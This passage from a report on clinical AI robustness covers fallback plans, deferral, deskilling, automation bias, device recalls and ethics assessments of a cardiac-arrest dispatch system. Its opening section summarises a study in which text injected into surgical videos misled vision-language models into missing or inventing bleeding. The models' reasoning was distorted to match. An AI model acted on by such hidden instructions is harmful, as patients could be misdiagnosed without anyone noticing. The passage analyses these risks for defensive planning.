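A follow-up study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), tested four newer models on 100 surgical video clips, with tasks such as finding polyps or spotting a sponge left in the patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% when misleading text appeared throughout the video. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 65% to 24%.

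The attacks could also produce false alarms. On ten clips without any bleeding, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 3% when the injected text claimed there was bleeding. Asking the models to reason step by step made Qwen more resistant to attacks that concealed real bleeding, but made GPT-o4-mini-high more vulnerable to them. The false text generally distorted the models' intermediate observations, such as how much blood was flowing, so a surgeon who read the reasoning might have found it consistent with the wrong conclusion.

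Developers have since replaced all these models, and the newer ones may be harder to mislead. But a hospital cannot infer this from higher accuracy, because the model that was most accurate under normal conditions still lost more than a third of its correct answers.

### How likely is an attack?

These researchers simulated their attacks, so they can show what an attacker could achieve, but not how often anyone tries. Clusmann and colleagues list criminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and hostile states as possible attackers. Ransomware is an easier way for most criminals to make money, because it works against any hospital, whether or not it uses AI, and requires no knowledge of medicine.

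Ordinary cyberattacks on healthcare are common. They increased between 2010 and 2024 and now compromise millions of patient records a year, according to Zhang and colleagues. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England in May 2017, although the attack was not aimed at them specifically. Outages can also happen without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including in hospitals.

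Tampering with a diagnosis is probably much rarer than locking an archive, but the lack of known cases is not very reassuring. Staff notice when an archive is locked, but when a hidden instruction causes software to miss a cancer, the error looks like an ordinary mistake. A hospital would probably find the cause only if it had kept the original input and the model's response.

For most hospitals, it makes sense to prepare for outages first, since they are frequent and affect many patients at once. The same preparations help against tampering, because staff who suspect it also have to switch the system off and work without it. Precautions against hidden instructions matter more when a hospital lets language models read outside documents, and more still if a model can order tests or change records without a person's approval.

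### Designing a fallback

A fallback plan needs to define failure, set a threshold for switching to a named replacement, and be rehearsed. Defining failure is harder than it seems, because a broken sepsis alarm is silent, just as a working one is when nobody on the ward has sepsis. The software should therefore show continuously that it is running, and someone should be responsible for noticing when it isn't.

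The table shows what a plan for a sepsis alarm might contain. The thresholds are illustrative, and a hospital would have to set them using its own data.

| Failure | Trigger | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The software stops | No new score for any patient for 30 minutes | Nurses calculate a simple points score from pulse, temperature and breathing rate for every patient |
| One patient's data are missing | No blood count six hours after admission | The points score for that patient |
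| The software gives wrong results | Twice or half the usual number of alerts in a day, or two missed cases in a week | A designated doctor investigates and decides whether to switch to the points score |
| Someone may have tampered with the system | The security team reports unauthorised access | Immediate switch to the points score; technicians preserve the records for investigation |

A low threshold for switching from the AI system to its fallback catches more failures but also causes unnecessary switches. If the system normally raises 20 alerts a day, chance alone will occasionally produce 30, so a hospital that switched at 30 would sometimes abandon a working system. The fallback also makes errors, so evaluators should measure both systems' sensitivity and false alarms on the same patients. Otherwise, the hospital won't know how much worse care becomes during an outage.

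Staff can help find gaps in such a plan. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* gives the example of an autonomous infusion pump, which controls the flow of a drug to a patient in intensive care. Interviews and simulations with clinicians might show that they need a manual override, alerts that show what the pump is doing, and training that keeps up their core skills so they can take over. The guidance treats such feedback as one check on safety requirements, to be combined with others.

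A rehearsal should include the return to normal operation. When the sepsis software restarts, it may raise alerts about patients doctors have already treated, or lack the measurements nurses wrote on paper during the outage. The plan should specify who enters these measurements and who decides when the system is safe to use again.

### An outage in breast screening

In Europe, two radiologists usually read each screening mammogram. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, one way to use AI is to let it replace one of them. Suppose a screening programme does this for 1,000 women a day, and a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. The first readings take 20 hours of radiologists' time a day, and the software does the second readings. If the software goes down, radiologists need another 20 hours a day to keep reading every mammogram twice.

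The remaining radiologists would have to find another 20 hours a day to replace it. Suppose that by postponing other work they can find eight. They can then do 400 of the 1,000 second readings, and the backlog grows by 600 examinations a day. If they work through it in order and the outage continues, the delays are as follows:

| Working day of the outage | Second readings outstanding at the end of the day | Extra wait for the last woman examined that day |
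|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.5 working days |
| 5 | 3,000 | 7.5 working days |
| 7 | 4,200 | 10.5 working days |
| 10 | 6,000 | 15 working days |

If the programme limits the extra wait to ten working days, women examined on the seventh day will wait longer than that. The programme therefore has about a week to restore the software, find outside radiologists or invite fewer women. Examinations that the first radiologist considers suspicious should not wait in this queue.

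The programme could avoid the backlog by relying on one reading. Suppose the second reading normally finds one cancer per 2,000 women that the first radiologist missed. In a five-day outage, single reading would miss two or three cancers, perhaps until the next screening round two years later. A delay of a week or two is probably safer, since few breast cancers change much in that time. For sepsis, however, an immediate but less accurate replacement is better than a good one that takes a day.

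When the software is running again, it may process 3,000 stored examinations overnight. If it flags 5% of them, radiologists will have 150 extra cases to discuss at the next consensus meeting, on top of the usual 50 or so flagged by the software. The fallback plan should also cover this backlog of flagged cases.

A fault that nobody notices is worse than an outage. If the software has given wrong results for ten working days, 10,000 women need a new second reading, which takes 200 hours in total. The radiologists have eight spare hours a day, which is already too few for the new examinations, so they can't also reread the old ones. This is a strong reason to monitor the number of cases the software flags each day.

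In the MASAI trial, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. A programme that employs fewer radiologists as a result keeps this saving only while the software works, unless it has arranged for others to take over the readings.

The programme could test the switch by disconnecting the software for a morning. The most important check is how the computer system handles examinations without a second result. If it treats a missing result as a normal one, it will send women reassuring letters based on a single reading.

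### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

Fallback can also work case by case through deferral, where the system handles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a clinician. This resembles the procedure for low-confidence results in one of ALTAI's questions.

Suppose software makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, 50 of them among the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. If clinicians take over those 200 and make 20 errors, the total falls from 80 to 50. But if the cases are also hard for people and the clinicians make 60 errors, the total rises to 90. A system should hand a case to a clinician when the clinician is more likely than the software to be right, and low confidence alone does not establish this.

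CoDoC, a system that researchers at Google and their partners described in 2023, applies this principle. It compares how often the AI model and clinicians were right in past cases with similar AI scores, then learns which scores to leave to clinicians. On stored mammograms from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with only three of the five commercial AI products the researchers tried.

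These figures hold only if clinicians perform as well on the deferred cases as they did when they read everything, which is uncertain. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting by AI gives radiologists a higher proportion of cancers than usual, which may subconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious. They may find more cancers, or recall more healthy women.

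The MASAI trial provides newer and stronger evidence for a more cautious approach. The software was used only to determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so a radiologist always read the images, whereas CoDoC can rely on the software's result alone.

Deferral does not protect against every failure. A model manipulated by a hidden instruction may still have high confidence in its output and so not defer the case. A new scanner can also make the software uncertain about far more images. If deferrals suddenly rise from 200 to 600 cases a day, clinicians face the same kind of backlog as in an outage, so the hospital should also set a limit on the number of deferrals.

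### Can doctors still manage without the system?

Most fallback plans assume that a clinician can take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provided the first direct evidence from routine care that this ability may decline. Four Polish centres used software that marks suspicious spots during a colonoscopy, switching it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after the centres had got used to it.

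Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used AI, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before it was introduced.

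Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. They also conclude that if doctors in a randomised trial of such software alternate between working with and without it, their results without it may be worse than usual, which would make the software seem more helpful than it is.

The study cannot establish that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI). The doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have differed; the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

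The results also varied between centres. Detection fell only from 21.7% to about 21% at one centre, but from 39.7% to about 28% at the centre that had started with the highest rate. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high detection rate often moves back towards the average by itself. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

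A prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
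|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had AI. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a decline to about 23% after the AI was removed, so a moderate loss of skill is possible. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have masked a loss.

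Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured skill after the doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Norwegian trial also excluded the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its software, but it would be less reassuring for one that loses it for a day, because an outage during routine use more closely resembles the Polish situation.

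Evidence from Japan is also inconclusive. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues (2026) report that detection without AI did not decline in their observational study, but they consider the studies so far too different for a definite conclusion. In their data, more invasive cancers were found without AI than with it (1.8% against 0.7%). They attribute this to differences between the patients, because the tumours averaged 2 cm and doctors would rarely need AI to see them.

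### Keeping the skill

Some doctors argue that losing a skill is not always bad. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish accepting a wrong suggestion from practising a task less because a tool does it reliably. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for polyps might take more care to inspect the whole bowel lining. In their view, practising a task less becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

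Detection in the Polish study was no higher with AI than before it, so there is little support for the idea that doctors' attention moved to something more useful. But the study did not measure other aspects of the examination, such as how long doctors inspected the bowel.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance both with and without AI, and practicing regularly with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose similar sessions for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to search systematically. Such practice would also test the fallback plan. But if AI improves detection, patients examined in these sessions miss that benefit, which is an argument for simulation. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials before anyone draws firm conclusions.

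In a survey of US healthcare workers reported by Scientific American (2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health in North Carolina, as saying that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". These opinions do not show how well clinicians perform.

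Tanner also quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Cleveland, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, many complications no longer require open surgery. The old skill became less necessary because keyhole surgery could deal with more of its own complications. The skills that AI replaces could also become less necessary, but a hospital would first need a technical backup that still works when the main system fails. A second AI product that depends on the same network and electronic record would not be enough.

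### Following wrong advice

During an outage, clinicians know they have to work without the system. If the system keeps running but gives wrong results, they have to notice the errors before they can respond. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny, makes them less likely to notice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The categories describe how suspicious an image looks, so a wrong choice did not always mean a missed cancer.

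The effect also appears outside experiments with images. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. In a study of prescribing cited by *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), clinicians abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in only about 5% of cases.

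The figures vary so much partly because the tasks differ. A doctor can look up a dose, but has no quick way to check an opinion about a faint shadow on a mammogram. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to the computer more when its output is hard to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists are more susceptible. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without AI advice. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a clinician who reviews every result will catch the software's mistakes. The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed.

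As a precaution, clinicians can record their own opinion before they see the AI result. This preserves an independent judgement and shows how often the software changes it, but it takes time, and clinicians can still change a correct answer to a wrong one afterwards. In the breast screening example, if the radiologist sees the software's marks first, the programme no longer has two independent readings, and the radiologist may repeat the software's errors.

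### Incident reports and recalls

Data from devices in use suggest that ordinary problems are much more common than exotic ones. Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about safety events with AI-based devices, from 2015 to 2021. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of the events. Actual harm occurred in 16% of all events. Only 7% of the events arose from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm as the others. The reports do not show how often such events occur, because many users never report them and nobody knows how many patients the devices served.

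*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices (4.8%), with half of the recalls coming within about 14 months of authorisation. The eventual share could be higher, because many of the other devices may not have been on the market long enough for problems to emerge. In the US, a recall does not necessarily remove a product from the market, and for software it may be an update.

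A low rate of device recalls also doesn't prove that devices are safe. People quickly notice when a device crashes, but they may not notice that it misses a few more cancers than it should unless a hospital compares its results with later diagnoses.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found few formal withdrawals. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had reported a clinical performance study, and missing information on such studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This does not prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls, since manufacturers that skip clinical testing may also be careless in other ways. A missing study is still a useful warning for a hospital choosing between two products.

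## What did assessors find when they applied the requirement to clinical systems?

In autumn 2020, Copenhagen's emergency medical service began using an AI system that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. Researchers had already tested it on recorded calls and in a randomised trial, and a team of experts later assessed it against the Guidelines. The trial's findings can therefore be compared with those of an ethics assessment of the same system.

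### Recognising cardiac arrest by phone

When a person's heart stops, every minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10%. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions until the ambulance arrives, but dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests. In Copenhagen, where the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, cardiac arrests make up about 1% of emergency calls, so each dispatcher hears only 10 to 20 a year.

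The Danish company Corti built the system. One model turns the conversation into text, and another uses the text to calculate the probability of a cardiac arrest. The probability rises if, for example, the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious and then mentions blue lips. An earlier version also analysed background sounds, because gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest. But according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), passing buses and scraping chairs caused so many false alarms that the developers limited the system to words.

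Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, compared the system with dispatchers on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. They tested the model only on calls it had not been trained on, but this was still internal validation because all the calls came from one service in one year. The later trial used the same measures on 169,049 live calls.

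| | Dispatchers, 2014 | System, 2014 | Dispatchers, 2018–2019 | System, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.5% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 33.0% | 20.9% | 55.8% | 17.8% |

In the 2014 calls, the system recognised 117 of the 253 arrests that dispatchers had missed, and missed only 10 that the dispatchers had recognised. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. But it also raised about 1,600 more false alarms than they did, or roughly 15 for each additional arrest it found.

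The comparison is less certain for two reasons. The researchers estimated the dispatchers' false alarms by searching the call logs for certain expressions, which may have missed some false alarms or wrongly counted other calls. They also used the system's classification at the end of each recording, when it would be too late to help. Blomberg and colleagues therefore called for a randomised trial, ideally one that measured survival.

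### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. When the system suspected a cardiac arrest during a live call, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

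The investigators randomised 5,242 calls and analysed 654, excluding the rest mainly because the national registry did not confirm a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that chance could explain. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Similar shares of callers received instructions for chest compressions, 64.8% with alerts and 61.9% without.

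The system performed almost exactly as it had on the 2014 recordings, although it now had to classify each call while it was in progress. This is good evidence of reliability over time within one service. However, dispatchers made little use of its detections. In 22 calls, they failed to recognise the arrest even though the alert was on their screen.

One likely reason is that more than four out of five alerts were false. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) suggests that dispatchers may have lost confidence in the system. Blomberg and colleagues also think they should have given the dispatchers more training.

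Another possible reason, which Sujan and colleagues also mention, is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial included only arrests that the system had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without help. The largest possible gain was therefore 9.5 percentage points, but the investigators had based their sample size on a 10-point difference. A rough calculation from the results suggests that the true effect was between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7, so the trial did not rule out a modest benefit, although it failed to show one.

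The same dispatchers also handled calls both with and without alerts. If the alerts taught them to recognise arrests sooner, they would have done better in the control group too, which would hide part of the effect. The investigators registered the trial publicly only in August 2019, eleven months after it began. This delay would be more worrying if the main result had been positive.

If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across both groups, but they would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 unnecessary emergency responses for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how many of the 54 patients would have survived and how long other patients would have waited, neither of which the trial measured. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that a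 study of patient outcomes would have needed several centres or about eight years.

The servers in the trial were also too small for the number of calls, and the system processed only 74.7% of them because of downtime. Its sensitivity of 85% applies only to those calls. According to Blomberg and colleagues, the downtime affected calls with and without cardiac arrests equally. If so, the system detected only about 64% of all arrests during the trial, fewer than the dispatchers did.

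Readers of later summaries could easily miss the negative result. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, write that the trial "further validated" real-time support for dispatchers, and give the two recognition rates without mentioning that the difference was not statistically significant. They also cite an observational study of 851 cardiac arrest calls, in which a machine learning model identified 36% of arrests within the first minute and dispatchers identified 25%. Like the 2019 Copenhagen study, this study compares software with dispatchers and does not show whether dispatchers do better when they use the software.

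### How the Z-Inspection team worked

Z-Inspection is a method for assessing AI systems against the Guidelines. Its developers first tried it on a device that predicts the risk of heart disease. To assess the Copenhagen system, Zicari and colleagues assembled about 30 experts in medicine, computer science, law, ethics and social science.

In the set-up phase, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, choose the team and define what it will assess. The assessment covers the setting as well as the software, so the Copenhagen team also considered callers, patients' families, paramedics and hospitals.

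The assessment itself has four steps:

1. The team describes how people use the system in practice. In Copenhagen, it interviewed the researchers who had commissioned the system and followed a typical call from the first question to the arrival of the ambulance.
2. Members describe possible problems in their own words, so that the categories of the Guidelines do not limit what they notice.
3. They assign each problem to one of the four principles, one of the seven requirements and a part of that requirement. Four working groups did this separately before a joint workshop, to prevent one view from influencing everybody.
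4. The team checks the claims made about the system against evidence.

In the final phase, the team makes recommendations and may continue to monitor the system. The 2021 paper covers the first three steps of the assessment and gives preliminary recommendations. Zicari and colleagues left checking claims to a later paper.

They describe the team as independent, but also call the exercise a self-assessment done jointly with the system's owner. Two of the authors, including the trial's lead investigator, worked for the Copenhagen service. Their involvement gave the team information that outsiders would not have had, but it also meant that people responsible for the system helped to judge it.

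Corti did not take part because the team wanted to avoid a conflict of interest. The team did not sign a confidentiality agreement, so it could not examine the model. It used anonymised data from the trial to reproduce the published results. This confirmed the statistical analysis, but the team could not test the system on new calls.

### What the team found

The team's final list has ten issues, three of which it placed under technical robustness and safety:

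- Accuracy: the system's many false alarms could tie up ambulances that other patients need. The team found no justification for the chosen balance between missed arrests and false alarms, and called for a firm decision on it.
- Resilience to attack: because nobody on the team could see how the model reached its results, it was hard to judge whether someone could manipulate them.
- General safety: it was unclear whether the system counted as a medical device, and therefore whether the authorities had examined its safety sufficiently. It had no CE mark.

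The team listed nothing under reliability, fallback plans or reproducibility. They left out the downtime during the trial, a striking omission because it affected a quarter of all calls and was caused by a simple lack of server capacity. The expert discussions produced many ideas about trust, autonomy and the dispatchers' psychology, but the team would have identified this problem directly by using a question from the 2019 assessment list about what happens when the system is unavailable.

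The system had learned only from Danish calls, and the team heard that it missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke another language, had a strong dialect, or were not with the patient. The team placed the language problem under fairness, which is reasonable, but it is also an important reliability problem, because under the Guidelines' definition a system that works only with some inputs is unreliable. The classification can affect the follow-up. The team recommended more representative training data, or a warning to dispatchers when a call differs from the training data. An engineer concerned with reliability would also want the sensitivity for each language, which Zicari and colleagues do not report.

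The team also identified nine tensions between values and classified eight as true dilemmas, meaning that any AI system for the same task would face them. This seems too pessimistic for the tension between fairness and accuracy, which the team attributed to bias in the training data. Better data could make the system more accurate for minorities without making it less accurate for others, so the dilemma may be specific to this system.

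The tension between autonomy and accuracy is harder to resolve. Some team members saw a case for making dispatchers follow the system's alerts, because it is more sensitive than they are and patients might die if dispatchers could ignore it. Others worried about a dispatcher having to follow a wrong alert. The trial's estimate of unnecessary emergency responses is an argument against making dispatchers follow every alert. A service could also compromise, for example by requiring dispatchers to ask again about breathing and consciousness after each alert.

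The preliminary recommendations were to:

1. help dispatchers understand the system's predictions;
2. make the training data more representative, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on the system;
3. involve future patients and callers in its redesign;
4. study how the dispatchers' questions affect its accuracy;
5. ask the authorities whether it needs a CE mark.

The first recommendation is based on the team's view that a lack of trust affected the trial. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also uses the Copenhagen system as an example of a tool that gives no explanations. The fourth recommendation is the most original. Dispatchers' questions partly determine the system's input, so changing the questions could improve its accuracy without changing the model.

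Zicari and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to apply the general Guidelines to a specific case. They concluded that independent experts should be able to assess such a system before anyone deploys it. In Copenhagen, the service put the system into use before the trial results appeared and before the team published its assessment. The organisation that owns a system is also free to ignore the team's recommendations.

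### A safety case for the Welsh ambulance service

Sujan and colleagues planned to examine Corti's system for the Welsh Ambulance Service differently, by writing a clinical safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety cases originated in the nuclear industry, and standards for health software in the English NHS also call for them.

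The 2022 publication is a protocol and contains no results. The researchers planned to first identify hazards, such as a missed arrest, and derive safety requirements for the whole ambulance service. They would then translate these into requirements for the model and the screen that staff see. Finally, they would test the system in simulated calls, measuring staff workload and how quickly staff recognised an arrest and acted.

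They also planned to interview 15 to 20 people, including call handlers, paramedics, managers and IT staff, about training, confidence in the system and how to investigate incidents. Two authors worked for Corti, which helps with access to design documents but is also a reason for someone else to review the finished argument.

Language was an obvious difficulty. Developers had trained the system on Danish, Swedish, American English and Australian English, and were still testing it with British English. The Welsh service also receives calls in Welsh, but so few concern cardiac arrests that there might not be enough data to train the system. The protocol would require the developers to provide evidence that the system could handle these calls.

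The Copenhagen results can illustrate how a safety case works. The table below is an example of how a safety case might connect hazards to evidence, and does not come from the Welsh study.

| Hazard | What the developer or service would have to show | What is known from Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| The system is down, and the dispatcher takes its silence as reassurance | Dispatchers can always see whether it is running | It did not process a quarter of the calls in the trial, and dispatchers could not tell whether it was running unless an alert appeared |
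| The system misunderstands the caller | It is sensitive enough in every language the service handles | It missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish; no figures by language |
| False alarms teach dispatchers to ignore alerts | Dispatchers act on correct alerts despite a realistic number of false ones | More than four in five alerts were false; dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite an alert |
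| Ambulances respond to false alarms while other patients wait | The service has enough ambulances for the expected number of alerts | Obeying every alert would have added 2.7% to emergency dispatches |

A safety case makes it harder to overlook downtime because its writers have to consider how each part of the service could fail. It also shows gaps in the evidence, such as the missing figures for languages. But its quality depends on whether the writers think of the right hazards, and someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that developers and regulators usually negotiate this, and they aim only to make the risks explicit.

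### Self-assessment in the SHAPES project

Most organisations cannot assemble 30 experts for months of workshops. ALTAI is a less demanding alternative, and its online version uses an organisation's answers to produce a list of recommendations and a diagram with a score for each of the seven requirements.

Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, applied the requirement to three of the seven pilots in SHAPES, an EU-funded project that tests digital tools for people over 60. One pilot used a smart mirror and sensors, including a fall detector, to support people with cognitive decline at home. Another used a camera to track people's movements during rehabilitation exercises. The third used phones and watches to monitor people with chronic diseases when they travelled.

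Each pilot's leader or coordinator completed the questionnaire on behalf of the team. The researchers then discussed the results with each pilot's developers, researchers and care providers in an online workshop.

Across the three pilots, transparency scored best and technical robustness and safety scored worst. Yet assessors made only five recommendations on robustness, all for the pilot with the smart mirror, compared with 43 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

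These results are difficult to reconcile. Some questions in the online tool generate recommendations. For others, users rate their own compliance from "non-existing" to "fully adequate", so a team could give itself a low rating without receiving any recommendations. But Rajamäki and colleagues also report that the scores in the diagram depend on the number of recommendations, and that the tool's developers have not published how each answer contributes. A pilot leader who sees a poor score for robustness therefore cannot work out which answer caused it.

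The five recommendations concern possible attacks, other threats and their consequences, misuse, how far critical decisions depend on the system's reliability, and the monitoring of changes. They are sensible, but none would lead the team to measure how many falls the sensor misses, or how often it reports a fall when someone has just sat down quickly. The published assessment does not include these figures either. A robustness score, whether low or high, is therefore not evidence of how well the sensor works.

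The participants called ALTAI reliable and easy to use, but found its recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply. Some asked for help with the questions. Rajamäki and colleagues responded by writing a shorter list of recommendations for similar projects. The list is useful for developers who need a starting point, although three pilots with one respondent each are a narrow basis for general advice.

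### Developers' priorities in AI-PROGNOSIS

In *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026) asked ten developers and data scientists from their AI-PROGNOSIS project how important each part of ALTAI was for their system, but not whether the system met it. The project develops models that estimate a person's risk of Parkinson's disease, forecast its progression and predict the response to medication.

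The developers answered on a scale from 1 to 3, and the researchers multiplied the averages by 10/3 to get scores out of 10. The lowest possible score was therefore 3.3, so a score of 5 is only a quarter of the way up the scale.

| Average importance | Parts of technical robustness and safety | Examples from other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 to 8.4 | Accuracy, reliability, fallback plans | Privacy, explainability |
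| 6.0 to 6.8 | Resilience to attack and security | Human oversight, data governance |
| 5.0 to 5.8 | General safety | Traceability, risk management |
| 4.7 to 4.8 | None | Effects on work and on society |

General safety ranked low, which is surprising for a system meant to inform decisions about medication. Perhaps the developers assumed that an accurate and reliable system would also be safe, or considered safety the responsibility of the doctors who would use it. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. When respondents called a part irrelevant to the project, the researchers left that answer out of the average, so a part that only a few people considered relevant could still have a high average.

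Saad and colleagues acknowledge that ten developers from one project do not represent the field, and that patients, carers and doctors might have set different priorities. Someone with Parkinson's disease might care more about what happens after a wrong forecast than about a small gain in average accuracy.

The project's work also did not strictly follow the ratings. The team tested its models with software that simulates attacks, although resilience to attack was only in the second band, and set up automatic records of model versions and outputs, despite the low rating for traceability. According to Saad and colleagues, working through ALTAI prompted early discussions about fallback plans and how to present uncertain risk scores to users. Those early discussions are the best argument for such an exercise, because these features are easier to change before a system is finished. But the researchers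 were describing their own project and had no similar project without ALTAI for comparison. They present their work as a case study and do not claim to have validated ALTAI.

### Criticism of ALTAI and the case for it

Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reviewed ALTAI as a tool for organisations in any sector. They welcome it as a practical advance on lists of principles, because its questions are about procedures that an organisation either has or lacks. They also consider its scope broad enough to cover most concerns about AI, and its recommendations valuable for organisations that do not know where to start.

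Like Rajamäki and colleagues, they criticise the scoring as opaque, because users do not learn how much each question counts or what the tool does with typed answers. ALTAI also recommends assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights before users begin, but failing that assessment does not lower the score.

Radclyffe and colleagues criticise ALTAI for not taking risk into account, a criticism that is particularly important in medicine. They compare software that allocates seats on an aircraft with software that controls the flight. One of the SHAPES pilots had a similar contrast, using AI both to estimate a meal's calories from a photograph and to identify health problems from sensor data. A single score for the pilot cannot show whether the more dangerous function has the stronger safeguards.

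Radclyffe and colleagues also want organisations to be able to compare their results with those of similar organisations, and think it unfair to hold a start-up to the standard of a multinational. Comparison could help a hospital choose between products, but a lower standard for small companies would be hard to defend in healthcare, because a missed cardiac arrest is just as harmful when the software comes from a start-up.

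They also object that organisations using ALTAI assess themselves, and propose independent audits like those in accounting. Rajamäki and colleagues agree that an independent assessor could offer valuable insights. The Copenhagen case suggests that independent assessors also need access to the system, since the Z-Inspection team could not examine the model or test it on new calls.

Radclyffe and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that ALTAI could protect organisations after a failure. They argue that an organisation with a high score could say it had done everything reasonably expected of it. But a high score may reflect one employee's opinion, and it doesn't show how often the system is wrong. Organisations could defend themselves better if they attached evidence to their answers. For a fall sensor, this could be the number of falls it missed and false alarms it raised in a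 test with older people, which an outsider could check.

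## Does a robust system also have to be transparent?

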